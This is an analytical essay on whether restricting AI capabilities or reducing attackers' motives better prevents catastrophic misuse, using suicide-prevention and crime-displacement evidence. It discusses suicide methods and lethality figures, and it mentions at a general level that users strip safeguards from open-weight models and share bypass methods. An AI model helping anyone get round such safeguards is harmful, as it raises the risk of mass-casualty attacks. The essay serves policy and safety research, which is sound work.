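# Restricting lethal means versus treating root causes as strategies against AI-enabled misuse

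## Two ways to prevent deliberate harm

Deliberate harm requires a person who wants to cause it and a method of causing it. Governments, companies and health services can make the method harder to get, or they can try to reduce the number of people who would use it. General-purpose AI systems have made that choice more important, because they may help ordinary users with technical tasks that once took years of training. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said its models could help people with minimal expertise create biological threats. Given a limited budget and limited political will, is it better to restrict dangerous AI capabilities or to reduce the number of people who want to misuse them?

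*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. This excludes accidents and cases where the AI system itself pursues a harmful goal. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass death or comparable damage, for example with a biological weapon. There is no long record of such attacks to learn from, but there is one for suicide prevention. For decades, researchers have counted deaths before and after a country removed a common method, and clinicians have tried to relieve the wish to die.

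### Means restriction and intent reduction

Means restriction makes a method of causing harm harder to get or less deadly, whatever the person's motives. *Reducing a Suicidal Person's Access to Lethal Means of Suicide* (Barber and Miller, 2014) describes three forms: blocking access physically, as with a bridge barrier; making the method less toxic; and keeping it out of people's minds, for example by discouraging news coverage of a new method. The AI counterpart is a capability restriction, meaning any measure that limits what an AI system can do or who can use it for a dangerous task. For example, a developer can train its chatbot to refuse questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, though the person asking may be just as hostile afterwards. Harvard School of Public Health's *Means Reduction Saves Lives* makes the same point about suicide, that restriction saves lives by making attempts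 less deadly without changing the underlying impulse.

Intent reduction lowers the number of people who want to cause harm, or how strongly they want it. The standard example in suicide prevention is screening for depression and treating it. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* (Sarchiapone, Mandelli and colleagues, 2011) cites an estimate that up to 83% of people who die by suicide saw a primary care doctor in the year before their death, and up to 66% in the last month, so doctors have a chance to act. But it is hard to know whom to treat, because the same review reports that most people with the known risk factors will never die by suicide. Means restriction avoids that problem because, as *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* points out, it covers everyone in a crisis whether or not they seek help.

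For AI, intent reduction might be a programme that persuades someone to leave a violent movement before they ask a chatbot about weapons. Writing on AI risk can easily overlook such measures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists six responses to intentional misuse, including identity checks on customers, disruption of malicious use and stronger model security, but none aims at motives. Defenders can also harden targets, for instance by using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly. Shah and colleagues call this societal readiness, and it can accompany either strategy.

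Barber and Miller give four reasons why taking away one method of suicide can save lives even when others remain. Many suicidal crises are short. In one survey of people who had seriously considered suicide in the past year, the suicidal period lasted under an hour for about 30%. The method people use depends partly on what is within reach. The share of attempts that end in death ranges from 1–2% for the most common methods to 85–90% for the deadliest. About 90% of people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide.

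The first of these reasons is the least likely to carry over to AI. Even within suicide research, the share of people who said they had acted within ten minutes of deciding to attempt suicide ranges from 24% to 74%, and the lowest figure came from people who had nearly died. Someone trying to build a biological weapon has to stay committed for far longer than ten minutes.

### Substitution and displacement

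Method substitution means switching to another method when the first is blocked. Displacement is broader and covers any shift after a restriction, whether to another place, supplier, target or method. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) uses "displacement" only for moves to another site, while criminologists use it broadly. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, lists five forms, in which offenders change the time, place, target, tactics or type of crime. The broad sense suits AI better because a user banned by one company might open an account with another, download a model, go back to textbooks or settle for a cruder attack.

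Displacement can be benign, when the new crime does less harm than the old one, or malign, when it does more. Often it does not occur at all. A 2008 review by Guerette and Bowers, summarised by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, looked at projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Displacement appeared in 26% of the instances where evaluators had looked for it. The opposite effect, in which crime also fell in places or ways that the project had not targeted, appeared in 27%. Changes of tactics, the nearest match to method substitution, appeared in 22%. These figures measure how often displacement occurred, not how much of the benefit it cancelled.

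### Why total deaths are the right measure

A restriction nearly always reduces deaths by the method it restricts, but that is weak evidence that it saved lives, because the people it stopped may have died another way. In 2003, for example, Toronto finished a suicide barrier on the Bloor Street Viaduct, and deaths at the bridge nearly stopped. Four years later, the first evaluation found no change in citywide deaths by jumping, which averaged 56.4 a year before the barrier and 56.6 after, according to the University of Bristol. Deaths at other bridges had risen from 8.7 to 14.2 a year.

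*Did the suicide barrier work after all?* (Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues, 2017) later compared the 11 years before the barrier with the 11 years after. Deaths fell from 9.0 to 0.1 a year at the viaduct and from 18.8 to 10.0 across all Toronto bridges, so the earlier rise elsewhere had faded. Sinyor and colleagues attribute that rise partly to press coverage of the viaduct. Deaths by jumping from any height fell from 57.0 to 51.3 a year, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

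Total deaths are the right measure, but they give a clear answer only when the restricted method was common or researchers have a good comparison group. Suicides by all methods in Toronto fell from about 248 to 212 a year over the same period, after correction for population growth. That drop is four times the number of deaths at the viaduct each year, so most of it must have had other causes. The viaduct had accounted for under 4% of the city's suicides, and an effect that small can't be distinguished from ordinary variation.

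Much of the literature still focuses on suicides by the targeted method, which are easier to count than the effect on all suicides. Steeg and colleagues pooled 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies, with the suicide rate by the targeted method as the main outcome and overall rates second. Of the 20 reviews, 14 examined displacement or substitution. AI companies may be similarly tempted to count the dangerous requests their own chatbots refuse. Like a count of deaths at one bridge, that count doesn't show whether people went elsewhere.

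### A formula for total deaths

Four quantities are enough to work out the effect on total deaths. Let d be the share of all deaths that one method causes, and c the share of attempts by that method that the restriction blocks. If nobody switched, total deaths would fall by d × c. Now let r be the share of blocked people who switch to something else, and h the relative harm of the substitute, meaning how deadly it is compared with the original. Switching brings back deaths equal to d × c × r × h. Subtracting these gives the net fall:

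**Fall in total deaths = d × c × (1 − r × h)**

In a hypothetical population, 1,000 people die by suicide each year, 400 of them by one method (d = 0.4). That method kills in 80% of attempts, so there are 500 attempts. A restriction blocks all of them (c = 1), and half of the 500 people switch (r = 0.5) to a method that kills in 40% of attempts, half the original rate (h = 0.5). The 250 who switch account for 100 deaths. Deaths by the restricted method fall to zero, and total suicides fall by 30%, from 1,000 to 700. These inputs are invented, but Britain's overall suicide rate fell by about the same proportion after the country replaced toxic domestic gas.

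The common objection to means restriction, which Sarchiapone and colleagues call the substitution hypothesis, is that people will replace one method with another. In the formula, this means r = 1 and h = 1, so the benefit is zero. Lowering either value restores some of the benefit. For example, half of it remains if everyone switches to a method half as deadly, or if half of them switch to one that is equally deadly.

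Restricting a method increases total deaths when r × h exceeds 1. With d = 0.4, c = 1, r = 0.8 and h = 1.5, they rise by 8%. Since r cannot exceed 1, this can happen only if the substitute is deadlier than the original, so the risk lies in restricting methods of low lethality. The Harvard School of Public Health warns of this possibility, but Barber and Miller call it unsubstantiated. *Associations between changes in the pattern of suicide methods and rates*, which compares South Korea, the United States and Finland, suggests that people can easily replace less lethal methods with more lethal ones. National trends cannot show that the same individuals switched, so the effect has not been documented, but the possibility is a reason to check h before restricting a method.

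Three complications matter when anyone puts numbers in.

- The values of r and h are averages over different people. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* found signs that substitution after pesticide restrictions varied by age and sex, and notes that its effect depends partly on how strongly a person intends to die.
- Time matters, because a restriction may only delay an attempt. Someone who switches after three years does not show up in a study that stops after one.
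- The formula treats blocked attempts as being as dangerous as the ones that get through. That is reasonable for suicides by a single method. It is much less safe for AI, where a filter might stop 99 novices and miss the one trained biologist who accounted for most of the risk.

### Applying the formula to AI, and to motives

The same terms apply if we measure expected harm instead of deaths. We can describe the effect of intent reduction with one quantity, k, the share of attackers it stops. Someone who no longer wants to attack does not look for another method, so total harm falls by the same share, provided the people who give up are as dangerous on average as those who carry on.

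| Term | Suicide prevention | AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| d | Share of all suicides by the method | Share of expected catastrophic harm that depends on the AI system |
| c | Share of those attempts that the restriction blocks | Share of those attempts that safeguards stop |
| r | Share of blocked people who switch method | Share of blocked users who turn to another model, supplier or source |
| h | Deadliness of the substitute relative to the original | Expected harm of an attempt using the fallback, relative to one using the unrestricted system |
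| k | Share of suicidal people who lose the wish to die | Share of would-be attackers who give up the aim |

Intent reduction prevents more harm than means restriction when k is greater than d × c × (1 − r × h). In the worked example, a programme would have to stop 30% of attackers to match the restriction. Against a method that causes only 4% of deaths, stopping 4% of attackers would match even a perfect restriction with no switching. As the number of routes to harm grows, each restriction covers a smaller share of the harm (d) and probably leads to more switching (r), while k stays the same. The choice then depends on cost, since a cheap filter with a modest effect may still be a better choice than an expensive programme with a larger one.

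For AI, h is closely tied to uplift, or how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use. If a restricted model offers large uplift over every fallback, h is small and blocking the model helps a lot. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate uplift for novices with less than $30,000 to spend. One curve relates the time a novice spends on an attempt to their chance of success, and a second describes how much time novices are willing to spend. Combining the curves gives an estimate of risk. The risk the AI assistant adds is the difference between this estimate with the assistant and its safeguards in place and the estimate without the assistant. Safeguards change the first curve by making success take longer, while reducing intent would change the second.

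### The main capability restrictions

AI developers have five main ways to restrict means:

- They can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it.
- They can train the model to refuse harmful requests.
- They can run automatic filters that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.
- They can limit dangerous capabilities to vetted users, whose identity and purpose they have checked.
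- They can withhold the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone with enough computing power could otherwise run and alter.

None of these is complete. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), removing data looks more promising against complex tasks such as weapons development than against simple ones such as writing offensive text, but developers struggle to find every harmful passage in very large datasets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes more generally that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice. Companies report high success on particular tests, such as the 98% refusal rate on bioweapons requests that Meta claimed for its Muse Spark model in April 2026. At best, such a figure estimates c for one model and gives no information about r or h.

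Withholding weights differs from the other measures because a developer cannot undo a release. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can still release a closed model's weights later, but can never withdraw them once they are public. After release, the company can no longer see how people use the model, and malicious users can remove the safeguards and share the altered copy. Each capable open-weight release therefore gives users blocked from other systems an alternative. It could even push h above 1, if attackers moved from a service that would have caught them to a model that nobody monitors. However, Tse and colleagues expect this risk to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because the largest open-weight models take substantial computing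 power and expertise to run and modify.

### Why no study measures catastrophic misuse directly

The Toronto researchers had data on 5,403 suicides and still could not determine whether the barrier had reduced deaths by jumping. There is no comparable series of catastrophic misuse events to count. Experimenters cannot ethically or legally help volunteers build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. They also have reason to withhold the most informative results, which could help an attacker. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on catastrophic risks as coming mainly from capability evaluations and expert assessments, with limited real-world exposure. Shah and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which developers have to prepare safeguards before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would make those safeguards necessary.

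Even well-run proxy tests give incomplete evidence. If a company's own testers cannot get dangerous help from a model, that is some reason to think outsiders cannot either, but Shah and colleagues caution that a real attacker may put in much more effort. Motives are even harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds significant uncertainty about how many people want an AI system to undermine human control and whether they could make that happen.

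Estimating these terms therefore requires different kinds of research. Natural experiments, in which access to a method changes for unrelated reasons or without random assignment, provide evidence on r and h for suicide, guns, drugs and terrorism. Trials of programmes that address motives provide evidence on k, and case histories of attackers record how they chose a method and what they did when it failed. Controlled tests of AI systems provide evidence on c and uplift. Estimates of d, the share of catastrophic risk that depends on AI at all, come mainly from expert judgement.

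## Theoretical arguments about means and motives

### Opportunity as a cause of crime

Criminologists were arguing about r, the share of blocked people who switch to something else, long before anyone worried about AI misuse. In the early 1970s Ronald Clarke and his colleagues at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, began to develop situational crime prevention, which removes opportunities for particular crimes instead of trying to reform offenders. In *Opportunity makes the thief. Really? And so what?* (2012), Clarke recalls that they were preoccupied with whether opportunity is one of the causes of crime, in which case removing it should lower the total, or only determines when and where people offend, in which case removing it will just move crime around.

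Most criminologists at the time traced crime to root causes such as maternal deprivation and relative deprivation, and they expected someone shaped by those causes to offend elsewhere if blocked.

An early comparison of steering locks gave both sides some support. England required the locks only on new cars, and thieves turned to older cars without them. Germany required them on every car, and car theft fell immediately and stayed down. The results differed because of coverage, which also matters for AI. If some developers add safeguards while others release similar models without them, a blocked user can switch to one of the unprotected models.

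Later studies supported Clarke. As Germany stepped up enforcement of a 1980 helmet law, motorcycle theft fell sharply, apparently because a thief who had not planned ahead would attract attention by riding off without a helmet. There was little sign that those thieves took cars or bicycles instead. Clarke and his colleague Pat Mayhew also pointed to the fall in British suicides after domestic gas became less toxic. In the United States, phone companies eliminated the cloning of mobile phones, a fraud that had cost as much as $800 million in a single year, and researchers found no shift to the next most common phone fraud. Guerette and Bowers's review found displacement in about a quarter of the instances examined. Of the 102 studies reviewed, 68 found no displacement at all, and in the others it never cancelled the whole benefit.

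Clarke concedes that findings like these show only that removing opportunities reduces crime, not that opportunity causes it. Most of the findings also concern theft, burglary and fraud. He argues that the approach extends to determined offenders, and cites work that breaks suicide bombings down into stages to find one that police can block. But the standard of success is different for such offenders. A city would welcome an 80% cut in car theft even though the remaining thieves carry on, whereas if a weapon could kill millions, the people who carry on might do nearly all the harm.

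### Bostrom's argument about the last few attackers

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Almost anyone could then destroy a city, and governments could not take the ingredients out of circulation. Bostrom argues that a few people in any large population would consider doing so, out of ideology, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide.

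Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing individuals and at cooperating with each other. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

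If a technology lets a single person devastate civilisation, changing motives looks like a poor defence, because reducing the number of people who would use it that way achieves little unless the number falls to zero. Bostrom estimates that halving the number would cut the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%.

The estimate depends on great uncertainty about how destructive a future weapon would be. Bostrom treats it as roughly equally likely that the weapon would let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. If 1,200 people each carried out one successful attack, they would cause the roughly 1.2 billion deaths that count as devastation even if each killed only a million. If there were 600 attackers, they would fall short of that threshold only if each killed fewer than two million. On a logarithmic scale, the range from one million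 to two million is about 8% of the range from one million to eight billion, so halving the number of attackers lowers the risk by about 8%.

Bostrom is not much more hopeful about restricting means. Controls on materials fail when the materials are everywhere, and censorship works only until someone else rediscovers the idea. He therefore considers preventive policing, going as far as cameras and microphones that everyone has to wear. He calculates that such a system would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He deliberately leaves out the arguments against surveillance, so the paper does not show whether the protection would be worth having.

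### Why the argument also applies to restrictions

A simple formula makes it possible to compare the two strategies. Suppose N people attempt an attack, and each has the same independent chance p of succeeding. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^N, so:

**P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

Intent reduction lowers N, and means restriction lowers p. The table shows what happens when each strategy halves its own term.

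| Starting point | No measure | Half as many attackers | Half the chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attackers, 0.1% chance each | 9.5% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 500 attackers, 1% chance each | 99.3% | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| 2 attackers, 90% chance each | 99% | 90% | 70% |

When the risk is small, it is close to N × p, the number of attackers times each one's chance of success, so halving either number roughly halves the risk. When there are many attackers and the risk is already high, halving either one barely helps. Halving p always helps slightly more than halving N, because (1 − p/2)² is larger than 1 − p, but the difference is noticeable only when each attacker is likely to succeed.

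Bostrom's objection to changing motives therefore also applies to leaky restrictions. If 8,000 people would each succeed at destroying a city, a safeguard that stops 99% of them or a programme that dissuades 99% of them would still leave about 80 cities destroyed. Partial success with either strategy is much more valuable when an attack remains difficult, so its value against biological attacks depends heavily on how difficult they would remain with AI assistance. Bostrom gives the example of a pathogen that could kill billions and that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. He expects civilisation would probably last no more than a few years after that became possible.

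The formula treats all attackers as alike, and dropping that assumption changes the comparison. If 99 novices each have a 0.01% chance of success and one expert has a 10% chance, the overall risk is 10.9%. A programme that dissuades 50 novices lowers the risk to 10.4%, and a filter that blocks all 99 lowers it to 10.0%. Stopping only the expert, whether by dissuasion or blocking, lowers it to 1.0%.

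If the most skilled attackers are also the most committed, both strategies will miss the same dangerous people. Otherwise, each strategy suits a different group. Restrictions work best on committed people who lack skill, since they need the help being restricted. Efforts to change motives are more useful with skilled people who are wavering, such as a trained biologist drawn to a violent movement, because they can manage without the AI system. AI assistance makes committed but unskilled people more dangerous than they used to be, which is a reason to put more weight on restriction than Bostrom's argument alone would suggest.

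Attackers are not independent of each other either. A published method of bypassing a safeguard raises p for everyone who reads it. Bostrom expects more people to consider an act once somebody has done it, so a successful attack may also raise N.

A restriction could also increase the number of attackers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, Ćirković argues that the residual's membership is not fixed and that totalitarian rule helps to create it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, whose persecution during China's Cultural Revolution turns her against humanity. Heavy surveillance could radicalise some of the people it was meant to catch. Ćirković recommends deradicalisation instead and says that even partial success would give us more time. His main illustration is fictional, so the size of the effect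 is unknown, but the formula omits this drawback of restriction if we treat p and N as separate.

### Changing motives or screening for them

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2011) share Bostrom's concern about a few attackers but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that harming is easier than benefiting, and that people now have the means to wipe out life on Earth. Scientific progress puts such means within reach of ever smaller groups, and in a huge population some people will want to use them. Since they think moral education is probably too weak to prevent this, they call for research into moral bioenhancement, meaning drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods that would make people more altruistic and just.

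*Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* (2022) explains that Persson and Savulescu have a second reason for wanting moral bioenhancement. They believe human moral psychology is poorly suited to the modern world, because people care far more about those near to them than about strangers or future generations. That may help explain weak action on climate change, but it has little to do with deliberate mass murder. Making ordinary people somewhat kinder would barely reduce the remaining risk of such attacks.

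Moral enhancement would have to be close to universal to reach the residual, because the people most eager to kill are the least likely to volunteer. John Harris's *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* objects that Persson and Savulescu seem to want a treatment that is infallible and compulsory for everyone. Harris also thinks that moral enhancement must consist largely of better reasoning. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) replies that effective enhancement depends on moral reasoning and does not replace it. The paper also defends an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that would predict people's decisions and prevent those that lead to atrocities. It argues that the machine would leave people free in most of what they do, and that protecting victims justifies the restrictions. Because the machine would not improve anyone's character, it is closer to Bostrom's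 preventive policing than to a cure for bad motives.

Another objection is that people disagree about right and wrong, so nobody can say what counts as a moral improvement. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (2025) describes this difficulty as fundamental, but it matters less here because almost everyone agrees that releasing a deadly pathogen is wrong. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, raises the harder problem that the moral failings that make enhancement attractive would also hinder it. For AI policy, the decisive weakness is that no existing drug or genetic treatment reliably removes the wish to commit mass murder, and advanced AI is already in wide use.

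More modestly, Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, propose developing measures of malevolence that people cannot manipulate, and using them for screening. They are mainly concerned with leaders, because dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's worst catastrophes, and such a person could do even more damage with access to transformative AI. Screening would keep malevolent people away from power without changing their motives, so it is a restriction based on motive.

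Screening makes most sense when few people have access to the dangerous technology. Bostrom accepts this exception to his argument. A new biological technique might need specialised equipment and expertise for its first few years, and closer checks on applicants to the relevant laboratories could then significantly reduce the risk. Screening the general public is much harder. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, a test that is right 99% of the time would find about 10 such people among 10 million chatbot users and wrongly flag about 100,000 others.

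Even for leaders and laboratory staff, no one has yet developed a test that a clever and dishonest candidate cannot beat. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that work on the problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that the organisation knows of fewer promising opportunities there than in its top priority areas.

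### The Misuse Chain and the cost to legitimate users

AI governance researchers have mostly left motives out of their frameworks. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe a "Misuse Chain" with three stages at which someone can intervene:

- **Capabilities:** an attacker needs an AI capability and usually other things too, such as chemicals or laboratory equipment. A developer can filter a model's answers, and a supplier can refuse an order.
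- **Harm:** the misuse then does damage by some route, such as a fake video spreading on social media. A platform can label the video or slow its spread.
- **Response:** afterwards, courts can punish the offender and governments can change the rules.

The Misuse Chain starts with a person who already wants to do harm. Punishment at the last stage may deter some people, but the chain has no earlier stage for preventing the desire to attack. That omission is understandable in a paper about when to restrict capabilities, but it means that a policymaker who works through the chain will never compare the cost of a filter with the cost of a violence prevention programme. The journal version, *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), keeps the Misuse Chain and cites DNA synthesis screening as an example of a restriction outside AI.

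Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They measure it by multiplying two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio compares how strongly the restriction affects misuse with how strongly it affects legitimate use.

The 2023 paper defines its second ratio, the Targetedness Ratio, inconsistently. The prose divides the percentage loss of legitimate value by the percentage reduction in harm, which would make a low number good, but the equation puts misuse in the numerator, which makes a high number good. The equation fits the rest of the argument, because the paper later describes restrictions with minimal effects on legitimate use as having a high Targetedness Ratio.

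In a hypothetical case, an AI model answers a million legitimate biology questions, each worth 1 unit, and 10 malicious ones, each with an expected harm of 50,000 units. The total expected harm is 500,000 units and the total benefit is a million, so the equation gives a Value Ratio of 0.5. The developer can choose between a narrow filter and a ban on all virology questions.

| | Narrow filter | Virology ban |
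|---|---|---|
| Malicious questions blocked | 90% | 95% |
| Legitimate questions blocked | 2% | 60% |
| Targetedness Ratio | 45 | 1.6 |
| Multiplied by the Value Ratio of 0.5 | 22.5 | 0.8 |

The narrow filter prevents 450,000 units of harm and sacrifices 20,000 units of benefit, or 22.5 units of harm prevented for each unit of benefit lost. The ban blocks slightly more misuse but sacrifices more benefit than the harm it prevents. These results depend heavily on the expected harm of a malicious question, which nobody knows for catastrophic misuse. If the true figure were 500 units instead of 50,000, even the narrow filter would do more damage than good.

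Substitution also affects the score. If half of the blocked attackers get equally good help elsewhere, the filter prevents only half as much harm and its score falls to 11.25. But students and doctors can also go elsewhere. If they switch as easily as attackers do, the filter also does them half as much harm, so the score stays at 22.5 even though the filter prevents half as much harm as before.

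Anderljung and Hazell prefer to intervene later in the chain where possible, because a platform or a court knows more about how someone used an answer than the developer did when the model gave it. They make exceptions when the harm is very large, later measures are too weak, or the restriction can be narrow. Chemical weapons are one of their examples. Researchers who reversed a setting in a drug discovery system got a list of over 40,000 toxic molecules within hours, and it would be hard to protect a population after someone had made and released one. Anderljung and Hazell think reducing the number of people who can cause harm is worthwhile even if some attackers could train their own model.

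Intent reduction could do well on this measure, because a programme that helps people leave violent movements does not stop students from getting answers about biology. It can cause other harms, such as police attention for people who would never have hurt anyone, and the comparison should include those too.

### Restrictions that erode

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that restrictions on AI get weaker every year, whereas the arguments so far assume that their strength is fixed. The most advanced models cost more and more to build, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. Misuse depends on reaching a given level, such as the ability to help a novice make a dangerous virus. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about the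 traces in ordinary soil.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. It reports that two years later another company, Mosaic, offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost, and that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. In the earlier formula, c falls as ways around the safeguards spread, r rises as more alternatives appear, and h approaches 1 as those alternatives catch up.

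Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, add that a policy built on a single chokepoint is brittle, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could suddenly undo it. They estimate that the models anyone can download are a few months behind the best closed models. Restricting access for longer would require governments to control open-weight releases and perhaps research, and they expect those powers to keep growing.

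All of these authors would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. Bernardi and colleagues divide the work into avoidance, defence and remedy. For a cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance might mean better detection of intruders, defence could use AI to protect the grid's software, and remedy would include backup equipment and plans for rapid repair. Like the Misuse Chain, this scheme has little room for motives. Avoidance makes an attack more difficult or costly, but the attacker may want to carry it out as much as before.

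Kapoor and Narayanan are encouraged by the history of computer security, where tools that find software flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years and have helped defenders more than attackers. The precedent is less reassuring for biology, because a company can send out a software patch in hours, while a new vaccine takes months to develop, make and distribute. Still, better vaccines would reduce the number of pathogens that could cause a pandemic, because, as Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, whether a given molecule or organism could cause one depends partly on how well people's immune systems can respond to it.

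Some of what these authors call resilience is means restriction at a different point. Toner, like Kapoor and Narayanan, recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favors such physical controls because they work whether the attacker used a closed model or an open one. So the disagreement is partly about which means to restrict. Physical controls lose effectiveness more slowly than chatbot filters, provided that attackers still need the materials. The post makes an exception for open-weight releases, which it would hold to stricter tests because nobody can reverse them.

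Restrictions that erode can still be worth having. Toner calls the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its general spread an "adaptation buffer", in which governments and companies know what is coming and can prepare. She supports limited measures to lengthen the buffer, such as keeping the newest models private for a while. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that restricting access might help in the short run. Bostrom thinks a short delay can be useful even if every dangerous technology is bound to arrive eventually.

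The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that once a capability spreads there is a 5% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and that defences take two years to build and then halve that chance. Suppose also that a restriction prevents the spread completely for two years and then fails.

| Policy | Chance of at least one attack in 12 years |
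|---|---|
| Neither | 46% |
| Two-year delay only | 40% |
| Defences only | 30% |
| Delay and defences | 22% |

In this example, the defences reduce the risk more than the delay does, which supports Toner's priorities, but the delay is still valuable because it reduces the risk in the years before the defences are ready. A six-month delay would help much less, bringing the risk down from 30% to about 28% when combined with the defences.

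Toner admits that her strategy could fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive at once. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is politically difficult because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies. The US government has invested little in it so far, they say, partly because restricting a few companies is easier. Extra time would also help programmes that address motives, which tend to work slowly but whose results would not fade as models became cheaper.

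## Natural experiments on suicide

### Domestic gas in England and Wales

In 1958, almost half of the people who died by suicide in England and Wales used domestic gas. During the 1960s, suppliers began making gas from oil instead of coal, which made it less toxic, and then replaced it with natural gas from the North Sea. These changes, which suppliers made to save money rather than to prevent suicide, eliminated a common method over about 15 years.

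*Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998) gives the totals for every year from 1958 to 1977. The table shows selected years, with suicides by other methods calculated by subtraction.

| Year | All suicides | By domestic gas | By other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1960 | 5,112 | 2,499 | 2,613 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | 2,368 | 3,346 |
| 1965 | 5,161 | 1,702 | 3,459 |
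| 1968 | 4,584 | 988 | 3,596 |
| 1970 | 3,940 | 511 | 3,429 |
| 1973 | 3,823 | 143 | 3,680 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | 23 | 3,670 |
| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

Gas accounted for about 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none in 1975. Over those years gas suicides fell by 2,345 and suicides by other methods rose by 324, so the total fell by 2,021, or 35%. Even if everyone in the additional 324 would otherwise have used gas, switching offset only 14% of the fall in gas suicides, which would make r × h equal to 0.14 in the formula for total deaths.

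However, the answer depends on the years chosen. From 1958 to 1977, gas suicides fell by 2,629 and other suicides rose by 1,275, which would put r × h as high as 0.48. But more than half of that rise had already happened by 1963, when gas suicides had fallen by only 269. Other suicides rose by another 266 between 1975 and 1977, when almost nobody was left to switch from gas. Much of the increase therefore probably had other causes, and the true value is likely well below 0.48.

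The economy may be one of those causes. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, note that suicide fell between 1962 and 1971 while unemployment rose, contrary to earlier British experience. But suicides by methods other than gas correlated with unemployment at 0.88 between 1955 and 1980. This is modest support for a background increase, because any two series that rise over the same period will correlate.

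Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, showed that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the gas became less toxic. He thought neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary organisations could have produced that pattern. He also found that suicides by other methods generally increased, markedly in some groups.

*Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (2000) found that among women and younger men, a rise in deaths from drug overdoses cancelled part of the benefit. Among older men, overdose deaths rose only slightly and suicides by all other methods fell, even though doctors prescribed the more toxic medicines more often to older men than to younger men. The national figure for switching is thus an average across groups that switched and groups that mostly did not.

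People usually see suicide as the result of strong inner motives. In *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988), the criminologists Clarke and Mayhew argued that if opportunity affects whether even suicide happens, it should also affect crime, most of which seems less deeply motivated.

That argument works well for theft but is less convincing for someone planning a mass killing, because a motive can be strong without lasting long. The gas figures show that people with intense motives do not always switch methods, but they provide little evidence about motives that last.

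### Weaker results in other countries

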